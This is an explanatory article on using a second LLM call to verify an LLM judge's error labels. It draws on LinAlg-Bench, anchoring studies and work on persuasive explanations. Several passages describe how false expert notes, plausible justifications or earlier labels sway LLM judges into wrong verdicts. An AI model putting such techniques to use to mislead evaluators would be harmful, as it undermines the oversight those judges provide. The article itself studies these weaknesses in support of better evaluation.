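# Using a second LLM call to check an LLM judge's error labels

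## What it means to check an error label with a second model call

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used to evaluate text. A developer gives it a question, another model's response and some criteria, and it returns a verdict. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) attributes the method's popularity to the limited supply and high cost of human evaluators.

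An LLM judge's verdict on a response is often just "right" or "wrong". Researchers who want to know why a model fails also ask the judge for an error label, which is a category of mistake such as "sign error" or "fabricated result". The judge picks the label from a taxonomy, a fixed list of labels with definitions. The LLM call that assigns the label is the first-pass judge. Some pipelines then make a second LLM call, the verifier, which reads the response and the label and decides whether the label is right.

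### Marking an answer and labelling its error

Suppose a model has to compute a determinant, a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (8, 2) and (3, 6), the determinant is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other: 8 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 42. The model subtracts in the wrong order and answers −42.

Marking this answer takes one comparison, −42 against 42. Labelling the error requires reading the working, deciding where it first went wrong, and choosing among perhaps ten categories. A judge might assign "arithmetic error", but the right label is "sign error", since both products are correct and so is the size of the result. A reader could even argue for "wrong method", because the model reversed the formula. Taxonomies use boundary rules to decide between two labels that are easy to confuse. *LinAlg-Bench* (Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J., 2026)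 has one that applies here, classifying a wrong answer of the right magnitude as a sign error, never an arithmetic error.

Benchmarks differ in how they have a judge label errors. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), an LLM looks for the first major error behind each wrong answer and names the skill that failed. The judge in *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, may give a failed run several codes and is instructed to include a category even when the failure only partly matches. That instruction probably catches more real errors but also produces more false positives, which are labels on responses that do not have the error.

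*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) compared how often people agreed with an LLM judge about whether an answer was correct and about what kind of error it contained. Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in eleven languages, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 5, marked every answer and checked it for several types of failure. One type, "Compositional Collapse", means that a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers assessed 179 of the same responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed with the judge about whether the answer was correct on 97.8% of the responses. They agreed about whether a wrong answer showed Compositional Collapse on 50.7%, when chance alone would have produced 45.7%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.932 for correctness and 0.093 for Compositional Collapse.

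Beesetty tested whether the category itself was too vague by recruiting a second native speaker for each language. The two sets of humans agreed with each other much better than the judge had agreed with the human labels, at a kappa of 0.659. Most of the problem was in the judge's prompt. When the same model worked from the instructions the humans had used, it reached 0.636 against the second set of humans. This evidence covers one category and eight underlying problem structures, and both sets of humans had seen the same illustrative example, which may have made their answers more alike. It is still enough to show that we can't trust a judge's error labels just because it marks answers almost perfectly.

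### Why a wrong label matters

Benchmark papers draw conclusions from how often each type of error occurs, so those conclusions depend on the error labels being correct. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, argue that models stop computing and start fabricating as matrices grow. Their main evidence is that the share of failures labeled "hallucination" rises from 17.0% to 47.1%.

In a made-up example, 100 failed answers include 40 with a sign error, 35 with an arithmetic error and 25 with a fabricated result. The judge labels ten of the sign errors "arithmetic error" and gets everything else right, so it is 90% accurate. But it reports 30 sign errors and 45 arithmetic errors, which leads readers to believe that the models struggle more with arithmetic than with signs. When each answer gets only one label, every false positive for one error lowers the count of another.

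The damage comes from mistakes that all go in the same direction. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which scatters labels, from systematic error, which shifts them in one direction, and notes that annotation error can bias results even when accuracy and agreement are high. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes testing for this harm directly by fitting the same regression separately to the true labels and the LLM's labels, then checking whether the differences between groups keep their direction and statistical significance.

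Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew a headline finding because of false positives for a single label. The study planted wrong facts in the instructions of some agents in three-LLM teams planning a trip. When every agent received its teammates' full outputs, the hallucination rate rose, and the first version of the paper interpreted this as errors spreading from agent to agent. But a judge that flags any statement in conflict with the facts will also flag a planner that correctly points out that the booking agent has the wrong city. The original runs had not kept the agents' outputs, so Rodrigues re-scored a later, unpublished version of the experiment, in which the rate had risen by 0.265. Three judges from three companies separated the errors an agent asserted from those it attributed to someone else. The change for asserted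 errors was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. No human labels back the new scores yet, so the size of the correction is provisional. Still, it seems fairly clear that mislabelling was more common in the condition under study because agents that see more of each other's messages have more errors to report.

Sometimes a failure fits more than one label in the taxonomy. In Beesetty's data, 50.1% of the failures showed signs of more than one category, and the software kept whichever category it tested first. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common error for eleven of the twelve models.

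### The verifier and its three verdicts

A verifier receives the first-pass label and the original response, and it returns one of three verdicts. It can confirm the label, correct it to another label from the taxonomy, or flag the case for a person to review. If the first pass labels the working that ends in −42 an "arithmetic error", a good verifier corrects the label to "sign error" rather than confirming it. Flagging would be reasonable if the taxonomy had no boundary rule to separate "sign error" from "wrong method".

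Developers use the same arrangement for other kinds of labels. In *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026), where the task is to find personal data in web traffic, an LLM reviewer gets the original message and the first set of annotations. Instead of annotating the message again from scratch, it adds what the first pass missed, corrects wrong labels, and trims or extends the marked text.

The checker, whether a model or a person, sees the proposed label before judging it, which limits what the result can prove. For *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark about public comments on proposed US regulations, one of the researchers checked a sample of LLM labels and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. The paper calls this "a verification check, not a blind re-annotation". In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three human reviewers upheld all 60 of an LLM's labels, and the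 paper likewise reports this as confirmation rather than agreement between independent annotators.

### Relabelling, voting and meta-judging

A developer with the budget for a second call could spend it in other ways, and papers do not always keep these apart.

In relabelling, the second call never sees the first label, so that label cannot influence it. The call gets the determinant working and the whole taxonomy and makes its own choice. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), the researchers told three LLMs to output the correct label for each item and not to evaluate the existing one. They kept the items on which the models' majority agreed with the original label and had a person examine a sample of the rest. The drawback of relabelling is that the second model must again choose among all the categories, and when its label differs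 from the first, the two labels alone don't show which is right.

Voting runs one judge several times and takes the most common answer. *Who Belongs in the Eval Set?* (2026) does this with an LLM classifier, taking the majority verdict from several independent samples and averaging their probabilities into a confidence score. Repetition evens out random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias. A judge that labels every wrong number an arithmetic error will give −42 that label every time.

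Panels of different models help less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their errors with the majority view of 100 human annotators per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

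effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With k = 9 judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise the figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Meta-judging evaluates an existing judgment. Silva and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include a verifier, since their meta-judge may validate, correct or critique another judge's evaluation. Most of the systems they survey, however, work with the judge's written reasoning. If the first judge had explained that "the model multiplied 8 by 6 incorrectly", such a meta-judge would rate that explanation for accuracy, coherence and fit with the rubric. A verifier in the narrower sense checks only the label and may never see the explanation. The difference matters because a fluent rationale can accompany a wrong label, and Silva and colleagues conclude that meta-judging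 mostly tests internal consistency rather than truth.

### The case for a check, and the case against

The first-pass judge has to choose among ten labels, while the verifier checks only one. A good boundary rule can reduce that check to something close to a calculation. For example, the verifier may only need to check whether −42 has the same magnitude as 42. It does, so the verifier should reject "arithmetic error". Such narrow questions ought to be easier to get right, but this advantage applies only to confirming or rejecting a label. A verifier that must also replace a rejected label has to choose among the other nine, unless the boundary rule identifies the replacement, as it does in this example.

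Many designs also withhold the first judge's reasoning from the verifier. If the verifier never reads that the model "multiplied 8 by 6 incorrectly", it can't rely on that explanation and must check the working, which correctly gives 8 × 6 as 48.

Even if the second call doesn't see the first judge's reasoning, the error label itself can sway its verdict. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, found that earlier scores and labels pull later judgments towards them, an effect known as anchoring. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts with one false note from a supposed expert.

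The two calls may also share a blind spot. If the verifier is the same model as the first-pass judge, or a similar one, whatever led the first call to report an arithmetic error in −42 may lead the second to agree. Kohli's correlated judges suggest that this could happen even with models from different companies, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that a fresh session of the same model and a different model catch partly different errors. Whether a second call helps depends on how often the particular verifier keeps right labels and catches wrong ones, which has to be measured.

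### Four outcomes and four rates

Each first-pass label is either right or wrong, and the verifier either confirms it or rejects it by replacing it with another label. The count excludes flagged cases because a person decides those.

| | Verifier confirms | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First-pass label is right** | A right label stands | A wrong label replaces a right one |
| **First-pass label is wrong** | A wrong label stands | The replacement may be right or wrong |

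If each response has only one right label, every case in the top right cell ends with a wrong label, because the second call replaced the right one. Four rates describe how the cases are distributed across the table.

- **First-pass accuracy (p)** is the share of first-pass labels that are right.
- **Confirmation rate on right labels (t)** is how often the verifier confirms a label that is right.
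- **Rejection rate on wrong labels (s)** is how often the verifier rejects a label that is wrong.
- **Repair rate (c)** is how often the replacement is right, among the wrong labels that the verifier rejects.

In the determinant example, the first-pass label is wrong, so the case counts against p. If the verifier rejects "arithmetic error", the case counts towards s. If it then chooses "sign error", the case also counts towards c. If it chooses "wrong method" instead, the label is still wrong.

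The share of right labels after the check is the sum of the right labels that survived and the wrong ones that the verifier repaired:

accuracy after the check = p × t + (1 − p) × s × c

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the same equation for models that revise their own answers. Its "confidence level" corresponds to t, and its "critique score" to s × c. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the idea to repeated rounds of revision.

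Suppose there are 1,000 labels, with p = 0.80, t = 0.95, s = 0.50 and c = 0.80. The verifier keeps 760 of the 800 right labels and wrongly changes 40. It rejects 100 of the 200 wrong labels and repairs 80 of them, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. If t is 0.85 instead, the verifier wrongly changes 120 right labels and still repairs 80 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 76%. The break-even point is t = 0.90. When most first-pass labels are right, rejecting even a small share of them can do more harm than missing half the errors.

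A developer also can't simply raise s while holding t steady. When Yang and colleagues prompted Llama3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, to look for errors in its answers, its average critique score rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its confidence level fell from 90.9% to 67.8%. A prompt that urged confidence lowered the critique score and raised the confidence level.

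## How one published pipeline labels an error and then checks the label

Agarwal and colleagues published LinAlg-Bench in May 2026, along with the questions that its verifier answers about each error label. The benchmark has 660 linear algebra problems on 3×3, 4×4 and 5×5 matrices (grids of numbers). Ten models attempted every problem once, without tools, and SymPy, a program for exact algebra, verified the correct answers. Of the 6,600 responses, 1,156 were wrong, and the pipeline labelled them all.

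The first-pass judge (the "Build Judge" in the paper) and the verifier (the "Validate Judge") both use Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at temperature 0. This setting makes a model choose its most probable output, so repeated runs give nearly the same result. A third stage then looks for patterns in the disagreements between the judge and the verifier.

### The ten main labels

The label has to describe the first step where the working departs from a correct solution, even if a later mistake is more obvious. The counts below are for the final labels.

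| Label | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model gives up on the computation or makes up results | 436 |
| Sign error | Right magnitude, wrong sign | 270 |
| Arithmetic error | Wrong magnitude, from a miscalculation | 223 |
| Misread input | The model copies the matrix wrongly before doing any arithmetic | 70 |
| Wrong method | The model uses the wrong algorithm from the first step | 59 |
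| Truncated response | The response ends without a final answer | 21 |
| Other | None of the other labels fits | 21 |
| Wrong format | All values are right, but the presentation is wrong | 19 |
| Memory loss | The model states a value correctly and recalls it wrongly much later | 9 |
| Carry-down error | The model gets a value right and miscopies it in the next step | 3 |

The remaining 25 failures have labels specific to eigenvalue problems. Eigenvalues are numbers that characterize a matrix, and finding them by hand means expanding a determinant into a polynomial and then finding its roots. This process can produce mistakes that don't occur in the other tasks, such as getting stuck in a loop of testing one possible root after another.

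### The first pass

The first-pass judge solves the problem before it reads the response. For the earlier grid with rows (8, 2) and (3, 6), it would get 42. (The benchmark has no 2×2 problems, but the procedure would be the same.) This order should make it harder for a plausible but wrong derivation to mislead the judge. Agarwal and colleagues trust Gemini to do this because they tested it on the benchmark, and it solved every problem that didn't involve eigenvalues. As a further check, they compare the judge's outputs with SymPy's answers. For eigenvalue problems, the judge receives SymPy's answer instead of computing its own and only has to find where the response went wrong.

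The judge then follows the response step by step to the first wrong value. Suppose the response says that 2 × 3 = 6, that 8 × 6 = 48, and that the determinant is 6 − 48 = −42. Both products are right, so the first wrong value is −42.

Two rules take priority over the judge's own reading of the mistake. The first, the truncation check, labels a response without a final answer as truncated, never as a hallucination. It doesn't apply here because this response has a final answer. The second, a boundary rule called the Magnitude Rule, labels −42 a sign error because it has the same magnitude as 42. For a vector or matrix, every entry must match in magnitude.

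*NovelAPIBench* (2026), which tests how a code-writing model learns unfamiliar programming interfaces, also puts its rules in a fixed order, and its LLM labeller must choose the first category that matches. Both pipelines put the rules in a prompt and rely on an LLM to follow them. Ordinary code could do some of this more reliably. LinAlg-Bench tells the tested models to put their final answers in a marked box, so a few lines of code could detect an empty box or compare the boxed number with SymPy's.

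Along with the label, the first-pass judge records which step went wrong, a description of the error, the solution method the model used, and its own confidence (high, medium or low). For −42, it might record a "sign error" at the final subtraction, with high confidence. This helps a reviewer find the mistake quickly. The judge in *CocoaBench* returns only a list of error codes, which software can read easily but which don't show a reviewer where to look. The confidence level in LinAlg-Bench doesn't affect the final label, but a developer could use it to decide which labels most need checking.

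### The verifier's questions

According to the paper's appendix, the second call receives the label and the original response, but not the first judge's reasoning or description of the error. The prompt also contains a question written for that label and a boundary rule. These are five of the ten, in shortened form.

| Label under review | Question | Boundary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sign error | Does the wrong answer have the same magnitude as the correct answer? | If the magnitudes differ, change the label to "arithmetic error" |
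| Arithmetic error | Does the wrong answer differ in magnitude from the correct answer? | A pure sign flip doesn't count |
| Hallucination | Does the model openly give up, make up an answer without valid working, or show fewer than two meaningful steps before stating a result? | Rule out truncation first |
| Wrong method | Does the model use a fundamentally wrong algorithm from the very first step? | A slip within the right method doesn't count |
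| Memory loss | Does the model state a value correctly, copy it correctly for a while, and then recall it wrongly at a much later step? | If the error comes at the very next step, it is a carry-down error |

If −42 has the label "sign error", the verifier gets the first question and should confirm the label. If the label is "arithmetic error", the verifier gets the second question and should correct it.

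Some of the questions are much easier to apply than others. A verifier can count steps to check whether a response has fewer than two meaningful ones, but the paper doesn't define "much later" as a number of steps. A value that goes wrong three steps after it first appears might be memory loss, or it might fit neither that label nor "carry-down error". The paper lists no questions for the four eigenvalue-only labels, so it is unclear how the verifier checked those.

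Each question also tests only one label. Suppose the response had begun by stating the determinant formula backwards, and the first pass had labelled it "wrong method". The verifier would check whether the algorithm was wrong from the first step. Arguably it was, so the verifier could confirm the label. But it would also have confirmed "sign error", had that been the label, because the magnitudes match. The Magnitude Rule should have led the first pass to "sign error", but the wrong-method question doesn't mention magnitudes, so the verifier might miss that the first pass had ignored the rule.

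### From verdict to final label

The verifier answers TRUE to confirm a label, FALSE to reject it, or NEEDS_REVIEW to flag it. When it answers FALSE, it can also name a replacement. A short rule turns this output into the final label:

```
if verdict is FALSE and the verifier named a replacement:
    final label = replacement
else:
    final label = first-pass label
```

The label changes only if the verifier rejects it and supplies a replacement. Suppose −42 reaches the verifier labeled "arithmetic error". If the verifier answers FALSE and names "sign error", the final label is "sign error", which is correct. If it answers NEEDS_REVIEW, the label stays "arithmetic error", as if the verifier had confirmed it. The label also stays if the verifier answers FALSE but leaves the replacement blank, even though it has called the label wrong.

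Agarwal and colleagues describe no case-by-case review of flagged answers, so a flag may never lead to a correction. The verifier confirmed 82% to 83% of labels at each matrix size, leaving about 200 unconfirmed. The paper doesn't report how many of those the verifier corrected, flagged, or rejected without a replacement. Most of the final labels may still be right, since 92.6% of those in a hand-labelled sample matched the researchers' own. But the published counts treat a doubtful sign error the same as a confirmed one. Agarwal and colleagues' dataset card shows a "validated" field next to the error label, which may let other researchers separate confirmed labels from doubtful ones.

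*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) has a similar weakness in its rule for assigning the final label. Software combines several judgments about a failed answer to decide whether the search or the model's use of the results caused the failure. If none of its conditions applies, the software assigns "Randomness", a category meant for failures that don't recur on retesting. Some cases get this label only because a judgment is missing. A separate "unresolved" label would keep undecided cases out of the counts in both pipelines.

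### The batch review

In the third stage, people reviewed the cases in batches, using a spreadsheet to find recurring disagreements between the two calls. When a pattern showed that a definition was ambiguous, they rewrote the judges' prompts. They repeated this process over several rounds.

The review also changed the taxonomy. An early label, "transcription", covered both misreading the matrix at the start and miscopying a value later. The researchers split it into "misread input" and "carry-down error". They also dropped the label "fluency masking" because it was too broad, and replaced it with "silent sign flip", a subtype of sign error in which a sign changes without any working to explain it. One of their examples closely resembles the −42 case. Qwen3-235B was computing a determinant whose correct value was 2,190. It swapped two rows of the matrix, which reverses the determinant's sign,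 but did not adjust for this and wrote −2,190.

A single disagreement over −42 probably wouldn't change anything at this stage. But if the two calls kept disagreeing over backwards formulas, the reviewers could add a boundary rule to settle whether they count as sign errors or wrong methods. The next run would then apply that rule to −42 as well.

Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether they relabelled all 1,156 failures after the last change to the prompts. If they didn't, some of the published labels may reflect older definitions. If they did, they may have tuned the prompts on the same failures they used to measure agreement.

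The paper also gives two accounts of who or what carried out the third stage. The main text describes a "three-stage automated pipeline" in which a "Meta-Auditor" resolves disagreements at batch level, and the dataset card also mentions a meta-auditor. The appendix describes a manual review by people. The difference matters because an automated auditor that resolved disputed cases could overrule the verifier, whereas if the review only rewrote prompts, the final-label rule would still determine each label. The appendix is probably more reliable because it explains the procedure and gives examples of what changed.

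### Which value the Magnitude Rule compares

The first-pass judge looks for the first wrong value in the working, but the verifier's sign-error question refers to "the wrong answer". For −42, these are the same number. But another response to the same problem might calculate 48 + 6 = 54. Its first mistake is a plus where there should be a minus, so the 6 has the right magnitude and the wrong sign, which makes this a sign error. The final answer, 54, doesn't have the same magnitude as 42, so a verifier that compared final answers would change a correct "sign error" label to "arithmetic error".

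The published labels suggest that the pipeline didn't always compare final answers. Of the 270 sign errors, 24 come from problems about rank (the number of independent rows in a matrix) or nullity (the size of the matrix minus its rank). Neither number can be negative, so a wrong final answer can't have the same magnitude as the right one. The labels for 5×5 determinants also suggest this. One way to compute a determinant is to add up terms with alternating signs, and in 34 of the 91 sign errors on these problems, the model got the alternation wrong. Reversing the signs of only some terms would rarely produce the exact negative of the correct total.

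Comparing the first wrong value with the correct one doesn't always work either. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-72B added a multiple of one row to another when it should have subtracted it, and got −1/5 instead of 31/5. Those values differ in magnitude, yet the label is "sign error". The label makes sense because the model computed 3 − 3.2 instead of 3 + 3.2, so the magnitudes match only if you compare the terms in the sum.

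It isn't clear why these labels remained after the check. The verifier may have applied its question loosely, or it may have flagged some of the cases, which would then have kept their original label. A developer who uses the Magnitude Rule should specify which value it applies to, with the same wording in both prompts.

### The missing reference answer

To answer the sign-error question, the verifier must compare the wrong answer with the correct one, but the second call supposedly receives only the label and the response. A response that ends in −42 doesn't contain the correct answer, 42, so the verifier must either work it out or receive it in a part of the prompt that the paper doesn't describe.

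To answer the questions for three other labels, the verifier also needs information from outside the response. It needs the correct magnitude to confirm an arithmetic error, and it must establish that all the values are right to confirm "wrong format". To confirm that a model misread the input, it needs the original matrix. If a model copies the 8 as a 3 and then correctly calculates 3 × 6 − 2 × 3 = 12, a verifier given only the response would find nothing wrong. These three labels and sign errors account for 582 of the 1,156 failures, or about half. A verifier can usually recognize a hallucination or a truncated response without the correct answer.

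The second call's prompt may well include the problem and even the reference answer. Agarwal and colleagues say that the call gets "only" the label and the response, but they may just mean that it doesn't get the first judge's reasoning. If the second call gets the problem but not the answer, it has to solve the problem itself. That would probably be fine for determinants, since Gemini solved all of them in the benchmark, even at 5×5.

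Gemini solved all 30 of the 3×3 eigenvalue problems, half of the 4×4 ones and none of the 5×5 ones. This is presumably why the first-pass judge received SymPy's answers to these problems. Without those answers, a verifier would often have compared the response with its own wrong answer.

The missing answer could have affected the check for at most 180 of the 1,156 failures, or about 16%. Eigenvalue problems make up 591 of the failures, and 519 of those are at 4×4 or 5×5. Of these 519, 339 ended up with the label "hallucination", which mostly depends on whether the model did the work, so 180 remain. The real number is probably lower, because Gemini can solve some of the 4×4 problems and some of the remaining labels don't depend on the answer.

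Other benchmarks are clearer about what their first-pass judges receive, so a reader can tell what each judge had to compare the response with. The judge in *CocoaBench* gets the task description, the expected answer, a summary of the agent's run and a shortened record of its actions. In *NovelAPIBench*, the labeller's inputs include the task, the model's code, the end of the error message and a summary of how the reference solution calls the programming interface.

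SymPy had certified an answer to every problem in LinAlg-Bench, so including it in both prompts would have taken almost no extra work. For problems whose answer nobody knows, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) proposes having an LLM use a candidate solution to tackle related questions. Higher accuracy on those questions suggests that the solution is right. This helps developers choose between solutions, but it wouldn't give a verifier the correct magnitude to compare with −42.

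The dataset card for LinAlg-Bench doesn't resolve the question, because Agarwal and colleagues list the files and a few of the fields there but not the verifier's inputs. Anyone who plans to rely on the eigenvalue labels should first look for those inputs in the part of the released judge code that fills in the verifier's prompt.

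## Deciding what the verifier is shown

The verifier's prompt could contain the response alone, the response and its error label, or the response, the label and the first judge's reasoning. Any of these prompts could also include a reference answer.

Suppose the first pass has labelled the −42 response "arithmetic error" and explained that the model multiplied 8 by 6 incorrectly. Both the label and the explanation are wrong. The table shows how each choice would affect the second call.

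| The second call sees | What this protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The response alone | The influence of the first label and of the explanation | The call has to choose among all the labels, and if it picks "sign error", someone still has to decide which call was right |
| The response and the label | The influence of the explanation | The words "arithmetic error" may still sway the verdict |
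| The response, the label and the reasoning | Overlooking the step that the first judge objected to | The false claim about 8 × 6 may persuade the verifier |
| Any of these with a reference answer | Mistakes in the verifier's own calculation | Someone has to produce a correct answer to every problem |

The first option is relabelling, because the call has no label to verify. Agarwal and colleagues used the second option for LinAlg-Bench. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025), a study of tutoring transcripts, used the third for a verifier from a different model.

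Every version should also include the original problem, because the verifier can't recognize a misread matrix without seeing the matrix. The problem matters more here than the original request did in Song's experiment with reviewers of code and documents. When those reviewers weren't shown the request, F1, a score that combines how many planted errors a reviewer found with how many of its findings were real, rose by 2.2 and 3.0 percentage points for the two weaker models and fell by 0.2 for the strongest. Song didn't test whether these differences were more than noise.

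### Adding a reference answer

Without a reference answer, the verifier has to solve the problem itself, and its check depends on how good that solution is. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), LLM judges answered each question themselves and used their own answers as the reference. This helped them catch wrong answers when their own were right, but made their judgments worse when their own were wrong. A verifier therefore needs a reference most on problems it can't reliably solve, such as the larger eigenvalue problems in LinAlg-Bench.

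A verifier may also disregard its reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and had 13 LLM judges mark answers against them. The judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference but conflicted with what the models had learned in training. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at marking against the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. In an error-labelling pipeline the reference should be right, so a conflict means the verifier's own solution is wrong. The reference is supposed to help in those cases, so it's worth testing whether the chosen model follows it.

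References can also be incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against their references accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. This is less of a problem in linear algebra, where SymPy can recognize equivalent answers. But even a complete reference doesn't show which step went wrong, so a verifier that compares only final answers would still mislabel the earlier 48 + 6 = 54 response.

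### Adding the first judge's reasoning

The first judge's reasoning can help the verifier find the first mistake faster, especially in long solutions such as a 5×5 determinant, which may take pages of working. But if the reasoning puts the mistake in the wrong place, it may make a wrong label look right.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, had 14 models judge the same answers to questions about images with and without a supporting explanation. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7%, and arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques had about the same effect. After seeing an explanation, the judges accepted 36% to 39% of even the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect".

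They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. On average, the explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, but didn't clearly change how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

If a verifier behaved like the average judge in the study, seeing the reasoning would raise its confirmation rate on right labels (t) from 76.7% to 87.4%, but lower its rejection rate on wrong labels (s) from 42.4% to 29.7%. If 800 of 1,000 labels are right, and 80% of the replacements for wrong labels are right, accuracy after the check would be about 68% without the reasoning and 75% with it. Both are below the original 80%. The reasoning helps here only because it makes a poor verifier reject fewer labels. The verifier would also confirm 141 wrong labels instead of 115.

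The rates for error labels will be different, since these judges looked at images and had no reference answers. The rates also vary by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers with a plain justification than without one (67.7% against 61.5%). LinAlg-Bench uses a version of this model for both calls. Instructions to judge conservatively helped on average, but they raised one model's rejection rate on wrong answers by 22.7 points and lowered another's by 1.0.

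Starting a fresh session, which hides the earlier conversation, may not help much by itself. Song found that reviews had an F1 of 27.1% in the conversation that had produced the work and 28.6% in a new session, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Explanations can sway people too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated wrong answers as more plausible if they had read an LLM's argument for them, and less plausible if they had read an argument against them. Whoever settles flagged cases should probably read the response before reading either judge's explanation.

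### How an earlier score affects a new one

If the verifier isn't shown the judge's reasoning, the label is still in its prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues studied the effect of showing an earlier verdict without its reasoning, starting with numerical scores. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts covered summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions.

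Each model received the same texts under three prompts. The first prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second added that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text's quality.

Including an earlier score in the prompt lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, and the share of texts that passed fell by 22 and 14 percentage points, respectively. Llama-3.3-70B's average fell by only 0.03, and Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear effect.

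The presence of an earlier score may matter more than its value. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with the plain prompt and 4.36 when shown an earlier score, and its probability of giving a 4 or a 5 was nearly the same whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. However, the researchers chose this task because the effect was strong there, and only one of three Llama models partly repeated the pattern.

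### How an earlier label affects a new one

The same researchers then tested categories, which are closer to error labels. They used 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, built on Llama-3-8B, had classified 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 judged the messages with and without an earlier label in the prompt. For the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong, the prompt showed the classifier's label. For the 219 that it had got right, the prompt showed one of the two wrong labels, picked at random.

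| GPT-4.1's answer | No label shown | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|
| **222 messages the classifier got wrong** | | |
| Right label | 48 (21.62%) | 25 (11.26%) |
| The classifier's wrong label | 146 (65.77%) | 181 (81.53%) |
| **219 messages the classifier got right** | | |
| Right label | 167 (76.26%) | 150 (68.49%) |
| The wrong label chosen by the researchers | 25 (11.42%) | 41 (18.72%) |

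Showing the old label cut the number of corrections almost in half. In the other group, GPT-4.1 switched to the wrong label shown in the prompt for 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly. Saying only that a message was a revision didn't reduce corrections in this way, and GPT-4.1 corrected 22.97% of the classifier's mistakes.

Showing GPT-4.1 the classifier's label mainly affected how often it disagreed with the classifier. Of the 222 wrongly labelled messages, GPT-4.1 gave a different label to 76 when it didn't see the classifier's label and to only 41 when it did. Its alternatives were right 63% of the time without the label and 61% with it. Showing the label therefore lowered the rejection rate on wrong labels (s) and left the repair rate (c) about the same.

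Anchoring explains only part of the failure. GPT-4.1 repeated the classifier's mistake on 146 messages even when the prompt contained no label. The two models may be prone to the same errors, or the people may have drawn distinctions that neither model's instructions made clear.

GPT-4.1 was no better than the classifier overall. Without seeing the classifier's label, it was right on 215 of the 441 messages, while the classifier was right on 219. Replacing all the classifier's labels with GPT-4.1's would have corrected 48 errors and introduced 52. Hiding the label from a second judge makes its answers more independent, but that isn't much use if the second judge is no more accurate than the first.

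### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two changes to the prompt. One told GPT-4.1 to reason step by step before answering, and the other warned it to disregard earlier verdicts and other metadata.

| Prompt | Classifier's mistakes corrected: no label / wrong label shown | Accuracy on the other 219: no label / wrong label shown | Correct judgments that moved to the label shown |
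|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.62% / 11.26% | 76.26% / 68.49% | 17 of 167 |
| Step by step | 36.94% / 22.52% | 68.04% / 62.56% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 29.73% / 22.52% | 74.43% / 74.43% | 7 of 163 |

Step-by-step reasoning led GPT-4.1 to correct more of the classifier's mistakes but also to make more mistakes on the other messages. Even with this reasoning, a wrong label in the prompt reduced corrections by 14 points and accuracy on the other messages by 5.

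The warning worked better. On the 219 messages that the classifier had got right, accuracy was the same whether or not a wrong label was shown, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. But seven correct judgments still changed to match the label shown, and the number of classifier mistakes corrected fell from 66 to 50.

The warning also raised corrections from 48 to 66 even when the prompt contained no label to disregard. Adding an instruction can change a judge's behavior in ways unrelated to the instruction's purpose, so developers should also test the warning on prompts without a label.

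Neither the warning nor step-by-step reasoning helped with numerical scores, so a warning that helps on one task may not help on another. On the one summary tested, an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's average by 0.43 points with the plain prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

### What the compliance test leaves open

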